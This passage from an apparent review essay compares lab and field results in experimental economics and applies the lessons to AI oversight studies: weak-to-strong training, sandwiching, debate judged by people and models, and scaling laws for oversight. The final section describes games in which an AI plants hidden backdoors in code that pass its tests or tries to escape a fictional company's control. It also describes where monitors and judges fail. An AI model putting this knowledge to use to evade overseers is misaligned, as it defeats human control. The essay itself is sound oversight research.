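Here a is how much bidders enjoy each drop in the price, c is how much they dislike each second of waiting, and d is the number of seconds between drops. On a fast clock, a is larger than cd, so bidders wait for a lower price. On a slow clock, cd is larger, so they pay more to end the auction sooner. Revenue is the same across the formats when d = a/c. The experiment's estimates were 0.27 tokens for a and 0.0143 tokens for c, so the reversal comes at about 19 seconds, between the two slower clocks.

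Clock speed, a background condition, can therefore reverse the direction of a treatment effect. The 1982 experimenters had little reason to worry about it, because standard theory treats auctions as if they finished instantly.

Katok and Kwasnica call clock speed a plausible but unproven explanation of the internet result. Lucking-Reiley's bidders also didn't know exactly how fast the price would fall, which may have made cautious people buy early. Even the slowest laboratory clock ran 2,880 times as fast as the internet one, so the burden of waiting was probably of a different kind. In the model in *Slow Dutch auctions* (Carare and Rothkopf, 2005), that burden is the trouble of coming back to the auction later, and within a certain range the seller earns more as it increases. The slow laboratory clock reproduced the direction of the internet result but not its size, with a gain of about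 3% instead of 30%.

Kessler and Vesterlund don't count this as a failure of laboratory methods. They separate features that come with laboratory work, such as being watched, from features of the decision itself, such as the speed of a clock, which an experimenter can set at will. They explain a similar conflict over charity auctions the same way. This is a fair defence of laboratories, but it doesn't help someone who needs a correct prediction in advance. Experimenters tested clock speed systematically only after a field study had contradicted the laboratory results. With a superhuman system, the result that contradicts the experiments might be the failure they were supposed to prevent.

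### Comparisons across many studies

Single cases can't show how often laboratory results hold elsewhere, because each side can choose its own examples. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, searched more systematically. They started with about 80 papers and kept 12 pairs of laboratory and field experiments. Researchers had explicitly compared the two experiments in each pair, and both experiments had estimated the effect of a treatment. Many pairs were loose matches. One compared computer mazes solved in a laboratory with running speeds in a playground. Another compared bribe-taking by Canadian students with bribe-taking by temporary workers in Burkina Faso.

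The 12 pairs include 21 effects measured in both the laboratory and the field. The rank correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the effects came in the same order of size in both settings and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The correlation would still be 1 if every laboratory effect were three times as large as its field counterpart. The result therefore suggests that laboratory experiments are fairly good at telling strong effects from weak ones, but it doesn't show whether they get the sizes right.

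Coppock and Green urge caution because researchers may be more likely to publish some comparisons than others. In their invented example, eight pairs have a correlation of 0.14, but it appears to be 0.76 if researchers never report two of them. The review's actual correlation also depends on how much weight one study of newspapers gets. It falls to 0.56 if all 17 of that study's outcomes are included instead of one. The review's appendix lists Lucking-Reiley's paper on internet auctions among those considered, but the paper isn't in any of the 12 pairs, so the correlation doesn't reflect the Dutch auction reversal.

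Herbst and Mas compared laboratory and workplace estimates of how much a worker's output rises when co-workers become more productive. According to Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?*, they found 11 laboratory experiments and 23 studies of real workplaces. A 1% rise in co-workers' productivity raised a worker's own by an average of 0.15% in the laboratory and 0.11% in workplaces. Herbst and Mas were surprised by how close these figures were, since even defenders of laboratory work had argued that only the direction of an effect might carry over.

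The individual estimates varied much more than the averages. Most of the laboratory estimates lay between 0.04% and 0.24%, so someone relying on a single experiment could easily have estimated the effect at less than half or more than double the workplace average.

Part of this variation may come from how researchers design their experiments. List describes a 2023 project by Huber and colleagues, who randomly assigned thousands of participants to different designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation in results between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. In a broader analysis, Holzmeister and colleagues found that choices of design and statistical method mattered more than the choice of population, and that allowing for all three roughly doubled the uncertainty of a typical estimate. A disagreement between one laboratory study and one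 field study is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory setting caused the difference, since two laboratory studies might disagree just as much. For the same reason, a debate experiment with one set of instructions and one judge does not reliably predict the results of even other debate experiments.

*Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments* (Tan, Zhao and Zizzo, 2023) is a newer survey of 520 publications from 2018 and 2019. It checked whether the participants, the country and the goods or money at stake in the experiments matched those in each paper's main claims. Field experiments were more likely to match than laboratory experiments, particularly when they tested policies. A good match makes a prediction more credible, but the survey didn't test whether the predictions came true.

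### Why effects carry over better than measures of character

Laboratory experiments have been worse at measuring people's character than at estimating what a treatment does. In the dictator game, a participant receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. Between 60% and 80% of people give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. These gifts are not a reliable measure of generosity, because they depend on how the experiment is set up. List describes an experiment by Cherry and colleagues in which participants first earned the money and then chose in complete anonymity, and over 95% gave nothing. In another version, participants could also take money from the other player, and far fewer gave anything, even though they still had all the same options to give.

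The all-causes model helps explain the difference. If the treatment and the background conditions contribute separately to the outcome, the background term g(Z) cancels out of a treatment effect, whereas a measured level of generosity contains all of g(Z), including where the money came from, what the other options were and who was watching. The contributions are rarely this separate in practice, but an effect can still keep its direction when the levels change a lot.

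Predicting how individuals will behave is even harder, because the people who give most in the laboratory must also be the ones who give most elsewhere. In 2019 Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested this by having the same participants play several games of this kind and face real situations in which they could help others. Participants' choices in the games explained little of what they did in those situations.

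Researchers also haven't agreed on what the games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games. In 34 of them, the researchers linked the games to real-world settings, 46 in all, ranging from charity and tipping to taxation and military action. With so many candidates, researchers can count any correlation they find as a success and, when they find none, say that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour. Naming the behaviour to be predicted before running the experiment would prevent this in both economics and oversight research.

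Experiments have been better at predicting how people's responses compare, even in research on generosity. Andreoni and Vesterlund found in the laboratory that women's giving depended less than men's on how much it cost them to give. Kessler and Vesterlund report that other researchers found the same difference in how donations respond to tax rates and in how people tip. The experiment could predict this difference without predicting the amounts people gave.

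If the economists' experience is a guide, the improvement in a judge's accuracy when debate replaces consultancy is more likely to carry over to a new setting than a language model's score on an honesty test. This is because the improvement is a treatment effect, whereas the score resembles a measure of character.

### What Levitt and List and Camerer disagree about

Levitt and List mainly doubt laboratory estimates of an effect's size. In Al-Ubaydli and List's restatement, laboratories are well suited to finding the direction of an effect but poorly suited to estimating its size precisely, because the size depends too much on the situation. Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. As Kessler and Vesterlund summarise his reply, the differences between laboratory and field affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and experimenters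 can remove most of them when they need to, for instance by recruiting professionals or raising the stakes. The main exception is observation, because ethics rules usually require participants to know they are in a study. Camerer found no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting had failed to predict behaviour there.

That record rests largely on six close comparisons, and Coppock and Green point out that Camerer judged them by different standards. In one, the two effects had the same sign; in another, the estimates were of similar size; and in a third, there was a modest correlation between people's behaviour in the two settings. Only two of the six met the criteria for Coppock and Green's own review. The comparisons are encouraging, but they are too few to show that mirroring a setting generally works. An experimenter also has to know which features to mirror, and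 in the Dutch auctions the clock turned out to be one of them.

Camerer argues that an experiment on students can be useful even if students don't behave like currency traders. If being a professional makes about as much difference in the laboratory as it does on the trading floor, a researcher can measure the difference and correct for it. For loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains) and impatience, Camerer found that laboratory estimates differed from field estimates by about as much as estimates within either setting differed from each other.

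Part of the dispute is about what experiments are for. Camerer thinks an experiment has to predict behaviour in a particular setting if it is meant to guide policy, but not if it is meant to uncover general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund object that a principle which holds only in the laboratory isn't general. They think experimenters shouldn't run an experiment if they expect the direction of its result to hold only in the laboratory.

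On direction, the two sides hardly disagree. Levitt and List wrote that qualitative findings probably carry over even from experiments that their concerns affect. Both sides also think that laboratory and field experiments complement each other, and by 2026 List was defending the laboratory against economists who considered it obsolete. List divides the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in a real market into four parts:

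laboratory effect − market effect = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

The four terms are the differences due to who the participants are, the artificial environment, their awareness of being studied, and their choice to take part. A natural field experiment, which randomises a treatment in people's ordinary setting without their knowledge, avoids all four. But it measures the effect in only one market at one time, and List treats applying the result elsewhere as a separate problem.

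The agreement about direction covers only the differences that Levitt and List had raised, such as scrutiny. Kessler and Vesterlund knew of no case in which those differences reversed an effect. Clock speed was not one of them, and it probably did reverse an effect. In AI oversight, capability is more like clock speed than like scrutiny, because it is part of the situation rather than a side effect of running an experiment.

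## Can a weaker model stand in for a human overseer?

In many oversight experiments, a small language model takes the place of a human overseer. It labels the training data or judges the debate, and researchers take its performance as evidence of how a person would do. The overseer is a background condition, and the Dutch auctions showed that a background condition can reverse the direction of an effect. A few studies have given the same debates to people and to models. In two of them, debate helped both, but in one from October 2026, it helped people while doing little for most of the models and making some of them less accurate.

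### How the weak-to-strong experiment works

The stand-in's job is simplest in the weak-to-strong experiment, where a small model only labels examples. Burns and colleagues train it on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a large model, called the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They then compare the accuracy of the small model, the student, and another copy of the large model trained on correct answers. That last accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do.

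The student might learn to repeat the small model's mistakes. It could do better, though, because a large model has already learned a great deal from predicting huge quantities of text in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also tell whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The small model's labels would then only need to indicate that this is the question to answer.

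The standard score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, GPT-2 scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so

PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7 = 46%

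The student recovered a little under half of the gap. A PGR of 0 would mean it did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR would mean it did worse. PGR is a relative score, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes remain. This student still got 22% of the questions wrong, compared with under 7% for the ceiling model. Researchers also use PGR to score other oversight methods. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a PGR of 45% for a model trained through debates judged by a weaker model.

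### Half the gap on quizzes, a tenth on human preferences

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it reached when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was close to it in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors.

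The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several answers a person would prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. This is the most worrying result because reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what human overseers do.

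Some simple changes to the training helped. One added a term that rewards the student for answering confidently, even when its answers contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another trained the models in stages, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. This worked well for chess, made little difference on the language questions and did not improve reward modelling. No method Burns and colleagues tried worked in every setting.

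Lang and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with newer models from a different developer. The students again beat their supervisors, but PGR varied widely. With GPT-2 as supervisor, it was 46% on the science questions, 21% on common-sense questions, and only 4% on yes/no questions about a passage of text.

The confidence term was also less reliable than it had seemed. On the yes/no questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, so the student did worse than GPT-2, its supervisor. When a larger model replaced GPT-2 as the supervisor, the term raised PGR from 18% to 33%, whereas in the 2023 experiments it had helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. Whether the term helps or hurts therefore depends on the task and the supervisor, so there is little reason to assume that it would have the same effect with a human supervisor.

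Lang and colleagues did better on all three tasks by letting the student ignore the supervisor some of the time. They trained the student to predict which questions it could answer correctly, and let it use its own answers for those. This training required questions with known answers, which they took from other datasets. For a superhuman system, questions with known answers would mostly be easier than the ones that matter.

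### Two ways the experiment differs from the target case

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman system. One is that a superhuman model will probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it should be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. If people label its training data, it may learn to imitate their labels instead of giving its own best answers. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small models.

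An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of yes/no questions correctly and the ceiling is 90%. The student agrees with 95% of the correct labels and copies 60% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%

which gives a PGR of 8.5 / 20, or 43%. If it copied 80% of the wrong labels instead, its accuracy would be 72.5% and its PGR only 13%. If it copied 90% of them, it would do slightly worse than its supervisor.

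The real students did copy some mistakes. On reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but this trend may not continue with human supervisors. Larger models are better at predicting people, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy.

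Burns and colleagues ran initial experiments with artificial supervisors that made different kinds of mistakes. Students did better when the mistakes were hard to imitate, which supports the worry about human supervisors. The confidence term could still help when the mistakes were easy to imitate. These experiments can't establish how easily a superhuman model would imitate real people. As a more direct check, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results look similar.

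The other difference is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers. A model trained on science forums has probably been exposed to questions much like those in a science quiz, along with good answers. The supervisor then only has to bring out something that was in the student's training data. A superhuman model's training data won't contain superhuman answers written by people, so its best knowledge may be harder to bring out.

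Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The newer model did much better than AlexNet, so a student model can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But the task was to recognise ordinary objects, which people do easily, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge that no human has.

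Both differences probably make the published PGRs too high, though other differences may make them too low. The small model labels every example alone, whereas a person could question the system, look things up or ask another model for criticism. The first superhuman systems may also be closer in ability to their overseers than GPT-4 was to GPT-2. But these advantages mostly improve the labels. They don't stop a student from copying the remaining mistakes, and a human supervisor might make that problem worse.

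### Putting people in the overseer's seat

Sandwiching experiments use real people as overseers. In Ajeya Cotra's original 2021 proposal, the non-experts could question and retrain the model, and the researchers would improve the method after each round of expert scoring. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which people could talk to a model but not retrain it. The results below come from four participants on each of two tests: MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, the timed test on long stories.

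| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Expert people (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tests. They reported learning to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. On the story questions, they asked for quotations and looked for them in the text.

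The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions. They also saw the correct answer after each question, an advantage that overseers of a superhuman system would lack. Seeing the answers may not have taught them much, because their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

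In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and offer a less flattering explanation for the success on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Those who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which is consistent with this explanation but could also just mean that people talked longer about harder questions.

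That strategy can produce impressive results without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others. Working alone, the person scores

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

Suppose also that the model gets 60% right, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones the person doesn't. Someone who follows the strategy scores

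0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76%

These invented figures are close to the real MMLU results, even though the person never checks anything the model says. The benefit comes entirely from knowledge the person has and the model lacks, so it disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. This is one way an oversight method can succeed with a weak system and fail with a strong one.

### Confirmation bias

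Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who believes that a system is usually right may judge its arguments too leniently, and that belief will become more reasonable as systems improve.

Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, discussed them with a model and could then change their answers. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

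Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by always accepting its direct answer, which was right 75% of the time. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong. The overall figures imply that they answered incorrectly in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, catching 72 errors might be worth 100 false alarms, even though a single accuracy score counts both mistakes equally. Elasky and colleagues make a similar point about training, that rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a right answer only misses a chance to reinforce good reasoning.

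Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their accuracy overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. In a second study, people who checked long GPT-4 answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

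These experiments come closer to ordinary oversight than the usual consultancy experiment, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with that consultant scores 50%, whereas an overseer who always agrees with a system that is right 99% of the time scores 99% without catching any of its errors. To measure the human tendency to defer, an experiment therefore has to use an AI that is right as often as the real system, whether the overseer is a person or a model.

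### The same debates, judged by people and by models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people and models judge debates about science-fiction stories. The debaters could quote from the full story, which the judges could not see, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Both people and models judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and the people were more accurate than the models in both settings. The human judges were a select group, because the researchers had kept only 21 of 30 recruits after training and testing.

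Kenton and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks, using only model judges. Debate again beat consultancy on every task. Against the harder baseline of a judge answering with no help, debate improved accuracy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge, but gave little or no benefit on other questions. The weakest judge did better without hearing the debate. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate also lowered its accuracy on the other text questions.

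In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o judged debates with almost equal accuracy. The 68 human participants, half of whom held views at odds with the scientific consensus, judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly. GPT-4o scored 69.8% when judging the same kind of debate.

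Results for people and weaker models diverged in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. They had no text hidden from the judges, so the judges were weaker only in knowledge and reasoning. The table compares the results for people and one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, with those of the 2024 study.

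| Study and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% | +10 points |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% | +22 points |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% | +19 points |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% | +2 points |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs | 52% → 51% | 52% → 48% | +2 points |

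The first figure in each pair is the judge's accuracy without help, and the last column compares the two changes. In the 2024 study, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over answering without help for both people and models. Debate also beat consultancy for both, but its advantage was twice as large for the models because the people gained much more from consultancy.

In the 2026 study, whether debate helped or hurt depended on the judge. Besides Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues tested four commercial models and three small open ones. When the models had no assigned beliefs, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, one of the small models, fell from 72% to 48%, about chance. When the models were told beforehand what to believe about the topic, debate significantly improved two others, GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to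 60%).

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The commercial ones could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to raise their accuracy and might lower it. The human result is also less certain than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below 50% and some of its members would probably have improved just by guessing again. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them, started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Debate probably did help the people, but perhaps by less than the headline 16 points.

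Gemma's result is harder to explain away. Researchers often choose a judge by the capability gap between it and the debaters, as measured by benchmark scores. Gemma and the human participants were both presumably far less capable than Claude Opus 4.5 on these subjects, and Gemma started with more correct answers than the humans did. Yet the same debates pushed the two in opposite directions, so two overseers can both be far less capable than the debaters and still respond differently to an argument.

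Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that may matter in debates where one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. Those judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony to summarise. With only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test human judges for the same two conditions. If people check claims that the model judge only summarises, the model is a poor stand-in for them, even if their benchmark scores match.

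### Which human weaknesses does a model judge share?

One-sided persuasion can mislead both people and models, though the models in the older experiments seem to have been more susceptible. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge became less accurate as they made the consultant more persuasive. Their human judges were easier to mislead in consultancy than in debate, often because they failed to draw out the passages that would have shown the consultant was wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Michael and others, where consultants caused many human errors by obscuring the evidence.

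People seem to have some resistance to a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy experiments, a correct consultant persuaded 75% of the people who had started with the wrong answer, while a wrong consultant persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, their model judges were about as likely to agree with a wrong consultant as with a correct one. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a method that fails with a model judge might still work with a person.

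Model judges don't reliably make the same individual mistakes as people. GPT-4o and the human judges were equally accurate on the COVID-19 debates, but they gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58%

of true-or-false claims. Their mistakes therefore overlapped only somewhat more than chance would produce. Two people might not agree much more often, and the comparison would mean more if researchers also measured that. But a debater that learns to exploit the mistakes of a model judge may be learning tricks that don't work on people, and may never discover the ones that do.

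Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o behave more like particular participants by giving it their age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. Its accuracy rose to 78.5%, well above that of the participants, and its agreement with them fell slightly, to 66%. In consultancy, the personas raised agreement from 52%, roughly chance, to 65%. Adding a persona can evidently make a model agree more with people under one method of oversight but not under another.

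Prior beliefs are another weak point. Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic and others a true one. Before the debate, the two groups together were right about half the time, much like the people, but accuracy depended heavily on the assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when assigned a true belief and 13% when assigned a false one. Debate lowered its accuracy with a false belief to 8%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons, so the experiment may partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions. The same group had already warned, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), that a model judge probably fails to reproduce human judgement where prior beliefs matter.

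Model judges also have their own biases. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, so they limited the number of words and showed the judge each debate in both orders. These precautions are sensible, but they remove the model's biases without making it err in the ways a person would.

A panel of model judges raises a further problem, because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they increased a panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven. When the copies discussed a debate, those in the minority often gave in, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion didn't make groups of people more accurate either, but it did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Researchers who use a panel to represent a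 group of human overseers should therefore at least avoid filling it with copies of one model.

Fatigue is the human weakness these experiments are least able to capture. A model that starts each debate afresh doesn't tire, and the human studies were too short to show much about fatigue. Carro's participants judged one debate each, Recchia's spent about half an hour on four questions, and Khan's spread 47 questions over four weeks. Someone who supervises an AI system for a living might judge hundreds of answers a week, nearly all of them correct. To learn how well that person would notice the rare wrong one, researchers would need to employ people for long shifts and plant a few errors late in the day.

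## Do results survive an increase in scale?

Programmes that work in a small trial often do much less good when a government extends them to a whole population. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn from Experiments?*, describe such declines as common and substantial. The causes of these declines matter for AI oversight, because a method that worked in a few hundred trials on small models may have to work millions of times on a much larger one. Some declines are real, but others are partly an illusion because the trial overstated the effect.

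### Why programmes shrink when they expand

Chance alone can make a useless programme look successful. Suppose that one in ten of the programmes researchers test works, that a trial detects a working programme 80% of the time, and that a useless one passes 5% of the time by luck. Out of 1,000 programmes, 80 working ones and 45 useless ones will pass, so a programme that passes has only a 64% chance of working. If all 125 go through a second trial, 64 working programmes and about 2 useless ones will pass again, which raises the chance to about 97%. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, suggest that policymakers wait until this probability reaches 95%, which in this example takes one successful replication. They mention a reading programme with promising early results that had no discernible effect when other researchers repeated the trial in five districts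 of Oklahoma and Texas.

Even among programmes that work, the one with the best result has probably had some luck. This is a form of the winner's curse, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues show that it gets worse as more researchers compete. Suppose every programme raises test scores by 2 points, and each trial has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points. The best of five results will average about 5.5 points, and the best of ten about 6.6. If a government expands the winner, the measured effect will fall to 2 points, even though the programme has not changed.

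Results can also fail to survive an increase in scale because the original participants were unrepresentative. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later study of a broader population found no effect. The early studies had concentrated on adolescent women, who may have responded more than other people. Researchers have a motive to choose participants who respond strongly, because journals prefer large effects. Researchers on tight budgets can also recruit more of these participants by accident, because people who expect to benefit will take part for less money.

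Scaling up can also change the setting. In Tennessee, a randomised trial called STAR found that smaller classes helped pupils. California then reduced class sizes across the whole state and had to hire so many teachers at once that more of them lacked experience and full certification, which reduced the benefit. To get better teachers, it would have had to pay more. Tennessee itself later gave money to its poorest districts to shrink their classes, and test scores didn't improve. But the average class only went from 26 pupils to 25, so the result is almost no evidence about the effect of small classes.

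Costs sometimes fall with scale. A programme for managing pupils' behaviour became cheaper per school as states trained their own staff. Spillovers, meaning effects on people outside the programme, can raise or lower the benefit per person as a programme grows. A course in job hunting may help a hundred people find work ahead of their rivals, but if everyone takes it, they are all competing for the same jobs. A vaccination campaign may do more good per person as it grows, because each vaccinated person also protects others.

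Oversight has similar problems. Researchers who try many oversight methods and report the best one will probably overstate its benefit. If specialists check 1% of a system's answers and its use grows a hundredfold, there must be a hundred times as many specialists, or they must check a much smaller share of the answers. An argument that fools one copy of an AI overseer will probably fool all the other copies too.

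### Why published nudges looked six times as strong

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice, such as by simplifying a reminder letter, but forbids nothing and leaves the financial incentives much as they were. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with those that two American government units had tried on a much larger scale. The academic sample had 26 trials and about 505,000 participants, while the government sample had 126 trials and more than 23 million. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted, such as getting a vaccine, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the government nudges.

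DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, which includes researchers not writing up disappointing trials and journals rejecting them. They estimate that a trial with no statistically significant result was one-tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result, and that the academic average would have been 3.9 points without this selection. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often used face-to-face contact, while the government units relied mainly on letters and emails.

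Small samples made the selection more damaging. The median treatment group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. With groups as small as those in the academic trials, a measured effect had to be roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach that threshold only if chance more than tripled the measured effect, and trials where this happened were the most likely to be published in a journal. A typical government trial could easily detect an effect of 1.4 points, and the units kept records of every trial, whether or not the nudge had worked.

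The 70% is a rough figure. The estimate of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, and DellaVigna and Linos concluded in a 2020 draft that publication bias could account for the whole gap. The government units also weren't repeating the academics' nudges, so the comparison doesn't measure how much any particular nudge's effect shrinks. Still, publication bias probably explains most of the apparent loss from expansion.

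Published results led the academics who knew them best to overestimate how well nudges worked in the government trials. When DellaVigna and Linos asked academics to predict the average effect, the median answer was 4 percentage points, while nudge practitioners predicted 1.95. Someone who knows oversight methods mainly from successful demonstrations could similarly overestimate how well they work. A laboratory could help by publishing the results of every method it tried.

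### Three things that grow in the AI case

The capability gap grows when a system improves and its overseer doesn't. Developers can increase model size and training without widening the gap if they replace both the overseer and the system with larger models. The number of uses can grow while the models stay the same, as when a company gains customers. A method might survive one of these changes and not the others. For instance, a debate judge might be as accurate over a million debates as over a hundred, but still be misled by a slightly more persuasive debater.

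### Scaling curves for the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat the oversight:

- In debate, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters, who argue for three rounds, are the opponents.
- In Mafia, a party game, five overseers discuss and vote on which player is secretly eliminating the others.
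- In backdoor code, the opponent alters a program so that it passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong answer to one chosen input. The overseer has to say whether the code contains a hidden fault.
- In wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer tries to stop it. Another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each game. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H,

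chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11, or 9%.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They expected a curve with three parts. Models too weak to play the game would all do equally badly, then ratings would rise in a straight line and level off once no further improvement was possible. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game that has a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, they used a statistical test to decide whether the data supported a flat part at either end.

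The effect of general ability on performance differed between games. In debate, greater ability helped judges but not debaters. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but overseers improved faster. Overseers also gained more than opponents in wargames. In backdoor code, opponents gained more, although they started from a lower rating.

These slopes bear on whether the size of the gap is all that matters, an assumption behind much work with weak analogues. Suppose an overseer has general ability x and its opponent has x + Δ, so that Δ is the gap. On the straight parts of the curves,

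overseer's rating = a + m × x

opponent's rating = b + k × (x + Δ)

overseer's lead = (a − b) + (m − k) × x − k × Δ

If the slopes m and k are equal, x drops out and only the gap matters, but they weren't equal in any of the four games. As both sides improve, the same gap becomes easier to handle in debate, Mafia and wargames, and harder in backdoor code. Testing a small model's oversight of a medium-sized one may therefore underestimate how well oversight works between stronger models in some tasks and overestimate it in others.

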